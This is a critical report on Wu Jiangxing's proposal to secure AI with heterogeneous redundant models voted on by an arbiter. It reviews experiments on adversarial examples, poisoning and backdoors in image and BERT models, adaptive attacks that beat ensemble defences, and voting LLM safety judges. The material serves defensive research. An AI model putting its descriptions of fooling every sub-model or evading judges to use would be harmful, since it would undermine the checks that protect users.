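# Wu Jiangxing's proposal to secure AI systems with heterogeneous redundant models

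## Why Wu thinks a single AI model cannot be secured

Wu Jiangxing is a Chinese network engineer who proposes to protect AI systems without trusting any one model. In his design, several different models process the same input in parallel, an arbiter compares their outputs, and the system replaces models whose disagreement looks suspicious. He calls the general idea endogenous security, meaning security that comes from a system's own structure rather than from added defences or knowledge of particular attacks. The underlying architecture is called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR). Before turning to AI, Wu and his colleagues developed this kind of cyber defence for servers, routers and similar equipment under the name mimic defence.

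Wu was born in Jiaxing, Zhejiang province, in 1953 and made his career in network switching, the technology that connects calls and routes data between users. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and directs the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological R&D Center in Zhengzhou. According to Hefei University of Technology's *Academic Report Notices* (2025), he has won three first prizes in the National Science and Technology Progress Award and held senior posts in state programmes for mobile communications and broadcasting networks. *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction* (Wu, 2026) also lists affiliations with Fudan University, Songshan Laboratory and Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. A newspaper report, *China Reports New Results in Endogenous Security for Next-Generation Networks* (Su and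 Ji, 2026), describes endogenous security as a body of technology that originated at Purple Mountain.

Mimic defence can be applied, for example, to a domain name server, which turns a web address into a numerical one. A mimic version runs several name servers on different operating systems and software, sends every query to all of them, and passes on the answer that most of them return. If an attacker uses a flaw unknown to the defenders to make one server return a false address, the other servers, which do not have that flaw, still return the correct one, and the mismatch reveals the attack.

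### Flaws that nobody can finish finding

Wu (2022) claims in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* that all software and hardware has functions its users don't know about. Some are accidental, and their number grows with the amount of code. No existing method can check a complex program completely. Others are backdoors inserted deliberately through the supply chain. Chips, design tools and components come from so many firms that, in Wu's view, no single country could control the whole chain. He concludes that a digital world free of flaws and backdoors is unattainable for theoretical, technical and economic reasons.

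Wu argues that the usual defences of patching, virus scanning and intrusion detection all need somebody to know the flaw or recognise the attack. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has a knowable probability distribution, and uncertainty, which does not. An undiscovered flaw is an uncertainty, so it won't match anything on a list of known attacks. Each extra security product also adds flaws of its own. If flaws will always exist and recognition will always lag, Wu reasons, the remaining option is to arrange components so that a flaw in one does not make the whole system fail. He models this approach on the innate immune system, which clears most invading microbes without having met them before.

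The premise about flaws is hard to dispute, but the claim about defences needs qualifying. A scanner still stops the attacks it recognises and fails only against unknown ones. Wu seems to accept this, since one of his requirements for endogenous security is that it work together with conventional protection.

Wu's case for relying on structure is based on what Wu calls the relative right axiom, the principle that everyone has shortcomings but many people doing the same task independently will rarely make the same mistake. Aircraft engineers were already using this principle in the 1970s, when they built flight controllers from several computers of dissimilar design that voted on the output. In such a system, a differential-mode failure is one where the components give different outputs, so the arbiter can notice it. A common-mode failure is one where enough components make the same mistake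 at once that the arbiter accepts it. Wu claims that in theory no differential-mode failure can get past DHR, and that a common-mode failure is extremely unlikely because an attacker would need precisely coordinated, simultaneous attacks on different components. Wu also claims that a common-mode failure would not repeat even if an attacker achieved it once.

This argument depends on the components making errors independently. Three teams that write flight software separately will probably make different errors, but if they all copy the same faulty library, the faulty output will win the vote. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a survey from two other Chinese institutions, names the independence of the components as the core assumption of the DHR model. Whether that assumption holds for a given set of components has to be measured.

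### From network equipment to neural networks

In 2024 Wu and several co-authors applied the argument to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. They sort its security problems by where they arise. Common problems, which every computer system has, arise in the software frameworks and chips that run the model. They count more than a hundred vulnerabilities in Google's TensorFlow framework since 2020, and cite a 2021 review in which the Chinese security company 360 found over 150 in seven machine-learning frameworks. They think the existing versions of mimic defence, in clouds and network devices, offer a feasible solution to these common problems.

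Individual problems belong to the learning algorithm and would remain on flawless hardware. Attackers exploit them in several ways:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. A few faint specks on a photograph of a stop sign, too weak for a person to notice, can lead a network to read it as a speed limit.
- A poisoning attack tampers with training data to damage the model. A spammer might slip thousands of junk messages into a mail filter's training set under the label "legitimate".
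- A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A face-recognition lock might work normally for years and still open for any stranger in one particular pair of green glasses.

Wu and his co-authors trace the individual problems to three "inabilities" of deep learning. Non-interpretability means that nobody can follow how a network gets from its training data to its answers, so nobody can reliably locate a fault inside it. Non-recognisability means that a model cannot determine whether its own output is right or wrong, fair or biased. Their example is the Microsoft chatbot that began producing profanities within 16 hours of going online, because users had fed it abuse. They call the third inability non-identifiability when they list it and non-inferability when they explain it. The second name fits better because the explanation concerns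 inference. They argue that models extract patterns from known data but produce no new knowledge, and so cannot predict threats unlike anything in that data.

Wu grants that the usual defenses work against the threats they target. Adversarial training, for instance, adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. But Wu argues that new attacks keep appearing, and that strengthening one model at a time never ends the race between attackers and defenders.

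The relative right axiom is awkward to apply to neural networks, though. To beat a mimic name server, an attacker must find separate flaws in separate products and exploit them at the same time. But an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools others too, because networks with different structures draw similar boundaries between categories. Wu and his co-authors acknowledge this problem, which researchers call transfer. They reply that models fooled by the same example still tend to give different wrong answers. If one network classifies a doctored picture of a cat as a dog and another classifies it as a toaster, the arbiter can still detect the disagreement. This is a much weaker property than independence, and it doesn't help when there are only two possible answers, such as "spam" and "not spam", because two wrong models must then agree.

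In the DHR loop, the system distributes each input to several sub-models, which do the same job by different means and work separately. An arbiter compares their results and decides the answer, for example by majority vote. If a sub-model's output looks anomalous, the arbiter flags it, and a scheduler resets, repairs or replaces that sub-model. Replacement distinguishes DHR from the old flight controllers, which had a fixed set of components. Wu points out that an attack that works once against a fixed set will work again.

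### How Wu has put the case since 2025

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Engineering*, write mainly about future networks and chips, and only briefly about AI security. They claim that DHR turns poisoned data, planted backdoors and flaws that nobody can fully trace into errors that a system can mask and correct, but they report no experiment to support this. They also suggest using generative AI to produce the many different components that DHR needs, and using DHR to protect AI applications. However, components from one generator may share that generator's weaknesses.

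In October 2025 Wu gave a lecture in Hefei on trustworthy AI systems. Hefei University of Technology advertised it as covering data privacy, adversarial attacks and robustness in large models.

Wu went further in a talk in Chengdu in January 2026. *Generative AI Is Evolving Fast*, a *Global Times* report (Ma, 2026), says he argued that generative AI has no definite safety boundary, because the computers that run the models will always contain flaws and the models will always hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods fluently. He cited OpenAI research that traces hallucination to the statistics of training data. Better data, training methods and model designs therefore cannot remove the uncertainty, he said, and human supervisors cannot keep up with the volume of AI output. He added that exercises in which one team attacks and another defends are of little use in most current applications, because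 most AI failures involve no attacker. He wants public safety standards for AI, like those in the car industry, that regulators can enforce.

DHR has a different task when it must handle plain errors rather than attacks. Accidental errors are not coordinated, which suits the relative right axiom. But if hallucination comes from the statistics of training data, as Wu says, then models trained on much the same text may well produce the same falsehood, and the arbiter will accept it.

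Wu again focused on attackers when he spoke in Beijing on 21 October 2026, at a conference of the security company NSFOCUS. The fullest account, Kandian Shibao's *Reshaping the Order of Attack and Defence with Smart Security* (2026), reads like the host's publicity. It reports Wu as saying that autonomous AI-driven attacks are passing the limits of human experts, and that AI is remaking both the search for flaws and the planning of attacks. He argued that passive defence cannot cope, so the industry must move from an "art of confrontation" to a "science of construction" and build security in from the design stage. The account gives no data for the comparison with human experts. East Money's *AI-Driven Autonomous Attacks Are Passing the Limits of Human Experts* (2026) repeats its wording almost exactly, so it is not independent confirmation.

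Wu spoke on the same theme at the Purple Mountain conference, which opened in Nanjing on 5 December 2026, and launched a book there on the philosophy and mathematics of endogenous security. Shen (2026) reports in *Sixth Conference on Endogenous Security for Next-Generation Networks Opens* that nearly 600 teams entered the online round of the hacking contest held alongside the conference. The finals had a track for endogenously secure AI, and the organisers had added a category that tests for common-mode flaws, to which the theory is most vulnerable.

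### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if Wu is right that no single model will ever be perfect, improving single models is still worthwhile, and simple arithmetic suggests that DHR makes good sub-models more valuable. If three models each err on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, and the system fails whenever at least two are wrong, it fails on 2.8% of inputs. If each model's error rate drops to 1%, the system's failure rate drops to about 0.03%, so a tenfold improvement in each model makes the system more than ninety times more reliable. But if all three models make the same mistake on 1% of inputs, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. Lowering it further requires better or more varied models.

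The argument that no model is perfect applies to every system, including DHR. DHR's arbiter and scheduler are software, so by Wu's reasoning they contain undiscovered flaws too. It would be fair to reply that a small arbiter may be much easier to check than a large neural network, but that is an argument about degree. If degree matters, the question is how much safety a given sum buys when spent on a second and third model instead of on a better first one, and the fact that no model is perfect doesn't answer it.

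Other Chinese security researchers put more weight on the model itself. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by the academician Fang Binxing, recommends building resilience into large models throughout training, deployment, operation and updating. This is compatible with Wu's programme, and his 2024 paper even counts the robustness a model gains from adversarial training as a form of endogenous security. Wu can fairly claim only that work on one model will not be enough by itself where failures are serious, which is a narrower claim than his slogans make.

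Of Wu's 2024 arguments, the claim that models cannot infer has aged worst. CCTV News's *AI Currently Faces Five Main Security Risks* (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, an official at China's cyberspace regulator, said on 1 September 2026 that some frontier models had become so much better at finding software vulnerabilities that they had upset the old logic of defence by patching. A vulnerability that nobody had found before was not in the training data, so a model that finds one has produced new knowledge. Wu's October speech relies on the same development, so he can hardly maintain that models are unable to reason their way to unknown threats. However, Wang also said, according to the same report, that tiny disturbances to an input can still produce wrong results and that deep learning's inherent fragility is hard to remove.

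Wu's argument doesn't depend on the claim that AI models cannot infer. Their persistent errors are reason enough to check one model's output against others. But he still has to assume that the sub-models won't all fail in the same way, and stronger models make that assumption harder to defend, because attackers can use them to search for an input that fools every sub-model alike. Defenders can also use stronger models to find and fix more flaws, though nobody can tell whether any remain.

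## Building models that fail in different ways

Wu's architecture needs sub-models that fail in different ways. Three identical copies of one neural network would add no protection against attack, since an image that fooled one would fool them all. Building networks that fail differently is hard, because an attack that fools one network often fools different ones too.

An attacker usually makes an adversarial example by following a gradient. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the model's error, changes each one slightly in that direction, and repeats. No pixel's value may change by more than a limit, written ε. Changes that raise one network's error also tend to raise the error of another network trained on similar images.

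*leaderboard cifar10*, a public comparison of attacks, gives an idea of how much an attack's success can vary between models. It covers nine networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Images made with a common gradient attack called PGD (projected gradient descent) fooled a VGG-19 network, apparently the one the attack was aimed at, 98.6% of the time. The same images fooled a Wide ResNet 62.1% of the time, a ResNet-50 55.7% and a PyramidNet 12.6%. They fooled an adversarially trained Wide ResNet of the same design 4.4% of the time.

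A different architecture may therefore block most transferred attacks or fewer than half, so developers have to measure how many it blocks. In this comparison, changing how one network was trained helped more than switching to any of the other architectures. This result counts somewhat against the view that strengthening single models is futile, although an attack aimed directly at the hardened network would succeed more than 4.4% of the time.

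### What a group of models has to achieve

The main experiments on making models fail in different ways are in *Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (Zhang, Chen and Huang, October 2024), which also sets out the three "inabilities" of deep learning. The paper lists Wu as a co-author who gave theoretical guidance and helped with the writing. The experiments test four sources of diversity: how the system processes its input, the weights (the numerical strengths of a network's connections), the training data and the training method.

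They start from what they call a safety space. For a model f and an input x whose correct label is l, the safety space is the set of changes ρ that leave the answer right, so that f(x + ρ) = l. Their ensemble, meaning a group of models with combined outputs, averages the probabilities that its n sub-models give to each label. A change is safe for the ensemble when

Σ P(fᵢ(x + ρ) = l) > Σ P(fᵢ(x + ρ) = l′),

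where l′ is the wrong label with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues infer that the system is unlikely to err unless an attack leads most sub-models to the same wrong answer.

That inference can fail with averaging, because the models that escape an attack may not be confident enough to outweigh the one that doesn't. Suppose an attacked model gives a cat picture 95% for "dog" and 3% for "cat", while two other models each give 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog". The totals are 1.55 for "dog" and 1.23 for "cat", so the ensemble answers "dog" although two of its three models were right.

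### Different inputs and different weights

To test input processing, Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 images from five classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and transformed them in eleven ways. Canny edge detection reduces each picture to its outlines. The local binary pattern records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbours. The other nine compute texture statistics. Zhang's team trained a separate ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on each version of the images, then attacked the networks one at a time.

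Before the attacks, every network scored between 94.9% and 98.8%. The attacked network fell to between 2.6% and 20.5%, while the best of the others always stayed above 92%. (Zhang and colleagues write that other models can keep over 0.9 accuracy when one drops below 0.01. The lowest value in their table is 0.026, so they may have meant 0.1.)

One accurate network is little use if the arbiter can't identify it, so the number of networks that kept at least 80% accuracy is more informative. Ten of the eleven did after attacks on two of the texture networks, but only four did after an attack on the local-binary-pattern network or on the network using a texture statistic called ASM. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy for the eleven networks' joint decision. The count of eleven also somewhat overstates their variety, because another of the statistics, energy, is usually defined as the square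 root of ASM.

Other experiments with transformed images suggest that most of the benefit comes from transformations that discard information, and less from the number of sub-models. An edge detector, for example, can remove faint specks before the image reaches any network. If these transformations do matter most, a developer could get part of the protection by putting one such filter in front of one model.

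For weight diversity, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks together on 100 ImageNet classes. They pushed each network to concentrate its weights on a few connections and penalised correlation between the networks' weights. Their reasoning is that gradients depend on weights, so different weights should give different gradients and make attacks transfer less. They compared the result with ADP, which diversifies the models' predictions, and DEG, which diversifies their gradients. The attacker worked on one of the three networks, and the ensemble then classified the altered images. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at ε = 0.005:

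| Attack | Single model | ADP ensemble | DEG ensemble | Weight-diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.66 | 84.68 | 84.36 | 83.98 |
| PGD | 11.23 | 29.74 | 46.04 | 56.44 |
| BIM | 2.21 | 26.40 | 39.26 | 51.32 |
| SPSA | 53.88 | 68.36 | 75.50 | 75.84 |

BIM is another gradient attack, and SPSA estimates the gradient from a model's outputs alone. Weight diversity did best against all three attacks, though its lead over DEG against SPSA is negligible, and it had almost no effect on accuracy on clean images. But an attacker who knew one network in three still lowered the best ensemble's accuracy by more than 27 points with PGD.

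Several things make these numbers look better than they are. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ε of 0.005 is little more than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, whereas tests on ImageNet commonly allow four. PGD and BIM ran for only ten iterations. The single model also scored higher against PGD at ε = 0.005 than at 0.003 (11.23% against 8.54%), which shouldn't happen, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still make the smaller ones. The attack was probably not finding the best examples available. The comparison also lacks an ordinary ensemble of three separately trained networks, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the diversity training and how much from using three networks.

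The theory behind the method also has a gap. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output for any input. Two networks can therefore have different weights but share every weakness, so the method needs networks that respond differently to inputs.

### Object detectors

The tests on object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, do include an ordinary ensemble for comparison. Zhang and colleagues built ensembles of three YOLOv3 detectors, one set with their diversity training and one without, and attacked the first detector in each. They call this a white-box test, but the attacker used only one sub-model, so it is a grey-box test as this report uses the term. The scores are mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. VOC and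 COCO are collections of photographs.

| Attack on one detector | VOC, ordinary | VOC, diverse | COCO, ordinary | COCO, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| DPAttack | 42.7 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 37.6 |
| TOG | 48.6 | 51.2 | 10.7 | 53.4 |
| DAG | 35.1 | 41.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 |

The TOG result on COCO is the paper's best evidence that diversity helps. The attack directly targeted one of three detectors. In the ordinary ensemble, the other two fell to about 10 along with it, so redundancy alone gave almost no protection. In the diverse ensemble, the other two stayed at about 50.

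On VOC, the same training added only 3 to 6 points, because the ordinary ensemble already resisted attacks fairly well. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. On clean COCO images, the diverse ensemble scored 2.7 points lower than the ordinary one, so their remark that it always does better holds only under attack. After the DAG attack on VOC, the diverse ensemble scored 41.1, below both of its unattacked members (43.2 and 44.3), so combining their outputs with the fooled detector's lowered the score.

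Zhang and colleagues also tried examples made against an unrelated detector. Scores generally fell, but the diverse ensemble stayed ahead of the ordinary one.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested a printed patch designed to hide the person holding it. The detector that the patch was made for and one other missed the person, while the third detected them. A majority vote would therefore have missed the person, although Zhang and colleagues present the result as a success for the ensemble. Two of the three detectors made the same mistake, a common-mode failure, in a demonstration that the designers chose themselves. A rule that reports a person whenever any detector sees one would have worked here, but it would also cause more false alarms.

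### When the attacker knows every sub-model

One of the paper's methods, EADSR, was tested against a harder attack, which followed the gradients of all three sub-models together. EADSR diversifies what the sub-models learn from the training data. It uses their current answers to choose among four adjustments: improving performance, increasing divergence, strengthening an individual model, or making the models' errors disagree. Wu's argument depends on sub-models giving different wrong answers when they err, which the last adjustment directly targets.

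Zhang and colleagues attacked EADSR on 100 ImageNet classes with five methods: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step; BIM and PGD, which take many; APGD, which adjusts its step size; and AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. EADSR lost accuracy under attack but was more robust than ADP and PDD against the repeated-step methods. PDD varies which neurons each sub-model switches off during training. At the stronger of two settings, EADSR reduced performance by about 4%.

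An attacker who knows all the sub-models can choose to attack just one, so the best white-box attack does at least as well as the best grey-box attack. The 56% in the weight-diversity test is therefore the most accuracy that ensemble would keep against a fully informed attacker with the same ε. The drop from grey-box to white-box accuracy measures how much of the protection depends on keeping the other sub-models secret. Zhang and colleagues used different methods in the two kinds of test, so their results don't give that drop for any one ensemble.

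White-box tests can also mislead if the attack doesn't suit the defence, as happened with ADP. Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed ADP in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). It trains sub-models to agree on the right answer but rank the wrong ones differently. Shown a cat, one model might have "fox" as its second choice and another "rabbit". They reported that this made adversarial examples harder to transfer and the ensemble more robust. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for thirteen published defences, including ADP, and got past them all. ADP lost most of its reported robustness. The 2024 methods beat ADP, but this is weak evidence that they would survive attacks designed for them.

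AutoAttack is also inconclusive because it runs a fixed set of attacks, which can miss weaknesses in ensembles that pick their members at random. One such system for CIFAR-10 kept about 91% accuracy against the full AutoAttack but about 18% against an attack designed for that system.

The best reply from Wu's side is that a white-box test gives the attacker information that DHR is meant to withhold. A real attacker would not have the weights of every sub-model, and the set of sub-models would change over time. The arbiter may also only need to detect a disagreement, even when it cannot recover the right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as limited validation of diversity, one component of DHR, and leave arbitration and feedback for later.

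This reply is strong for a service whose models stay on the operator's machines, but weaker if the sub-models are public networks or light modifications of them. An attacker can then build a stand-in ensemble and search for examples that fool every model in it. Such examples are more likely to transfer to unseen models than examples made against one network. A fair test of DHR would give the attacker a stand-in ensemble trained the same way as the real one. The 2024 experiments don't include that attacker, who is weaker than the white-box attacker but much more realistic.

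Research since then has become clearer about what kind of diversity helps. A paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, breaks the loss of an ensemble under attack into the average loss of its members and three kinds of diversity. The idea is easiest to see with squared error, where the error of an averaged prediction equals the members' average error minus their spread around the average. A small change ρ moves member i's output from fᵢ(x) to roughly fᵢ(x) + ρ·gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient. The spread of these new outputs has three parts:

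- the spread of the original predictions (prediction diversity)
- the spread of the gradient terms ρ·gᵢ (gradient diversity)
- a term for how predictions and gradients vary together (cross diversity).

Methods that diversify only gradients, the stated aim of the weight-diversity method, leave out two of the three. The members also need to differ without losing much accuracy, because a higher average error can cancel the gain from their spread.

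*Understanding and Improving Ensemble* (2023) reports that attackers can still fool individual members of a defended ensemble. Its method trains each member on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble, with extra help for the weakest member. This improved four existing ensemble defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both white-box and black-box attacks (in the latter, the attacker cannot see the models' internals). The stronger version of Wu's programme therefore probably combines diverse models with adversarial training.

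### Poisoned data and backdoors

Attacks on training pose a different problem because they damage the sub-models before they are put into use. Zhang and colleagues tested an image defence called ATA on CIFAR-10. It protects an encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures to turn an image into features that a simple classifier can use. The defender plants backdoors for every class, then trains the encoder to ignore them. The defender hopes this also disturbs the weights that the attacker's unknown trigger relies on. Repeating the process produces several repaired encoders with different weights, which form an ensemble.

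ATA cut the success rate of three backdoor attacks to almost zero, and accuracy on images with the trigger was close to accuracy on clean ones. But the defender's practice backdoors were made with BadEncoder, one of the three attacks tested, so the result against BadEncoder may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. It is also unclear how much the ensemble added, because defences that repair a single encoder have cut BadEncoder's success rate to around 2%.

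The experiments on text don't test parallel models. In one, Zhang and colleagues took a single BERT language model with a backdoor and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on a small clean sample. On film-review sentiment, ordinary fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 16.5% but also cut accuracy from 91.6% to 62.5%. When they enlarged the sample by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words, the figures were 13.9% and 81.6%. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and the varied data mainly helped by restoring accuracy.

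In the other text experiment, Zhang and colleagues repaired a backdoored model in three different ways and trained one final model to imitate all three. They tried six attacks on three datasets and two sizes of BERT. The backdoors' success rates in the final model ranged from 6.1% to 31.1%, and the highest came from an attack whose trigger is a style of writing rather than a particular word. The values in their table average about 15%, although they give 24% in the text. Accuracy on clean sentences fell from about 89% to 79% on average, a considerable loss, though they call it insignificant. In both experiments one model gives the final answer, so an arbiter would have nothing to compare. The experiments show that variety can help repair a model, which is useful but differs from Wu's claim.

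DHRGNN, the defence against poisoned graphs, is closer to Wu's architecture, but it merges cleaned graphs instead of taking a vote between complete models. One component cleans the citation graph, another works from the papers' features, and a third merges the two cleaned graphs. The test task was to sort scientific papers by subject using their contents and the citations between them. It used two datasets, Cora, with 2,708 papers in seven classes, and Citeseer, with 3,312 in six. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the data with two attacks, Meta, which altered up to a quarter of the links, and Nettack, which made up to five changes around chosen papers. Over ten runs, DHRGNN generally lost less accuracy than four other methods, and it matched an ordinary graph network on clean data. Both attacks were several years old, so neither was designed to beat DHRGNN.

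*DSGNN Dual Shield Defense for Robust Graph Neural Networks* also supports combining the two views. Its system handles faulty links and faulty features in parallel channels. Like DHRGNN, it then merges the channels into one answer instead of having an arbiter compare finished answers. It averaged 81.24% on Cora and 71.94% on Citeseer across various attacks, ahead of five other defences.

None of this removes the problem of shared poisoned data, which can plant the same backdoor in every sub-model. Processing the input differently in each sub-model could help when it destroys the trigger. For example, an edge detector would probably erase a faint colour tint. Input processing wouldn't help against plainly wrong labels, because it doesn't change them.

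Splitting the training data is a more general defense against poisoning. Suppose a developer divides 50,000 images among 50 sub-models so that no two share an image. Ten poisoned images can then corrupt at most 10 sub-models, and the other 40 can outvote them. But 500 poisoned images, only 1% of the set, could reach all 50. Each sub-model would also train on just 1,000 images, which would make it less accurate.

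Splitting also fails if all the sub-models are built from one pretrained model that already contains the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues start their text experiments with such a model and repair it by training on clean examples, beginning with 5% of the original data. A defender without trusted data could not use that repair, however many sub-models they had.

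## Deciding between models that disagree

When sub-models disagree, the arbiter must pick one answer or decline to answer. Majority voting counts each sub-model's top answer once. Averaging, the rule behind the 2024 paper's safety-space condition, picks the label with the highest summed probability.

Voting and averaging can produce opposite answers, and either can be wrong. Suppose three models sort messages into "spam" and "not spam". If they give the right label probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, it wins the vote, but its average is only 0.37, so averaging picks the wrong label. If they give it probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, it loses the vote, but its average is 0.62, so averaging picks the right label.

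Averaging the models' outputs suits accidental errors if a model that is nearly certain is usually right. Under attack, that confidence is misleading, but voting limits a fooled model to one vote in three. The 2024 experiments used both rules but didn't compare them.

The 2024 paper also describes an ensemble's safety space as the intersection of its sub-models' safety spaces, meaning the changes that every sub-model withstands. By that definition, adding a sub-model could never enlarge the safety space, and the ensemble would be no more robust than its weakest member. But a majority vote among three models needs only two to be right, so its safety space includes every change that at least two of them withstand.

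The arbiter can also treat disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two systems that did this. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This rule fits Wu's argument well because it needs only one sub-model to differ from the rest, but it works only where stopping is safe.

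### When the models fail together

The earlier figure of 2.8% for three models that each err on 10% of inputs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) applies when their errors are independent. If all three instead fail together on 5% of inputs, and each still errs on 10% overall, then each errs on about 5.3% of the remaining inputs (0.05 / 0.95). If those remaining errors are independent, two or more models are wrong on about 0.8% of the remaining inputs. Across all inputs, two or more are wrong on about 5.8% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008), about twice the earlier figure. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each would still be right on 90% of inputs.

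Requiring a unanimous answer doesn't help with these common-mode failures. In a two-way choice with independent errors, unanimity would cut wrong answers to 0.1%, but the system would give no answer on 27% of inputs. With the shared failures, it would still give a wrong answer on 5% of inputs, because the models all make the same mistake on those inputs.

The relative right axiom implies that people working separately will rarely produce such failures. Knight and Leveson tested a closely related assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

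Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. In one of these, some students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

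This result refutes independence for that task but bears less directly on Wu's claim. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test and still disagree. An arbiter could have noticed some of the 1,255 shared failures. Knight and Leveson also warned that other programs might behave differently, and said voting could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

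Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, where 115 such tests were expected. Many programs calculated the circle passing through three points when they needed the smallest circle enclosing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

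Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, but no group of three failed more than 419. The 95th percentile for the groups was also 419, which suggests that one shared mistake caused most of the failures that remained after voting. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test had any failures, so a developer who knew to choose Codex would not have needed voting on this task.

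### Comparing answers in free text

An arbiter can check whether two programs return the same number, but the outputs of language models are harder to compare. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" give the same answer in different words, while two long medical answers may match word for word except for a tenfold difference in the dose.

One solution is to have another language model compare the answers. Shuai Wu (not Wu Jiangxing), Li and colleagues (2026) built Council Mode, which sends each question to several different frontier models and has a further model combine their replies. They report a 35.9% relative reduction in hallucination on HaluEval, a standard test. Cambridge Consultants' *Teaming LLMs to detect and mitigate hallucinations* (2025) also combines different models, to detect when a hallucination is likely.

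Neither system came from Wu's groups, but both use the basic DHR idea of checking different models against one another. Council Mode also shows a difficulty with applying this idea to text. Its arbiter is a language model that can hallucinate, so the system again depends on a single model at the last step. The argument that an arbiter is small and easy to check doesn't apply to this one.

Another solution is to ask the models a question with only two possible answers. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small models that judge whether another model's reply is harmful. Each outputs 1 for harmful or 0 for safe, and the system flags the reply if at least two output 1. The paper comes from Fudan University's Institute of Big Data and builds on Wu's theory, but Wu is not an author.

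Chen and colleagues tested all 20 possible groups of three judges drawn from six models of different families, each with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Five target models answered 5,000 prompts, of which 30% were benign, 30% malicious, 20% complex and 20% borderline. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters supplied the reference labels. For comparison, three copies of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, voted on the same replies.

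In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were harmful according to the reference. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the judges flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe replies that they flagged. All figures are percentages, and those for the mixed judges are medians over the 20 groups.

| Target model | Precision, mixed | Precision, copies | Recall, mixed | Recall, copies | False positives, mixed | False positives, copies |
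|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 51.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| phi-4 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 21.6 | 30.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 37.9 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 36.6 | 12.9 | 4.8 |

On the two GLM targets, the mixed judges raised fewer false alarms than the copies did but missed more harmful replies. Chen and colleagues write that the gain on GLM-4-9B-Chat didn't come merely from flagging less. Judging by the medians, though, the mixed judges flagged about 6.6% of that model's replies and the copies about 8.8%. On the Qwen targets, the mixed judges caught more harmful replies, but their false alarms more than doubled. The mixed judges had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on only two of the five targets, in one case by 0.2 points. Mixing the judges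 mostly changed how strict the filter was, in a direction that depended on the target.

The headline result, from one group of three judges, is a "lift" of up to 16, meaning that flagged replies were 16 times as likely to be harmful as replies in general. The median lifts for the five targets range from 4.1 to 8.4. Chen and colleagues attribute the 16 to GLM-4-9B-Chat, but that can't be right by their own figures. About 7.8% of that model's replies were harmful, so even a filter that flagged only harmful replies would have a lift of about 13.

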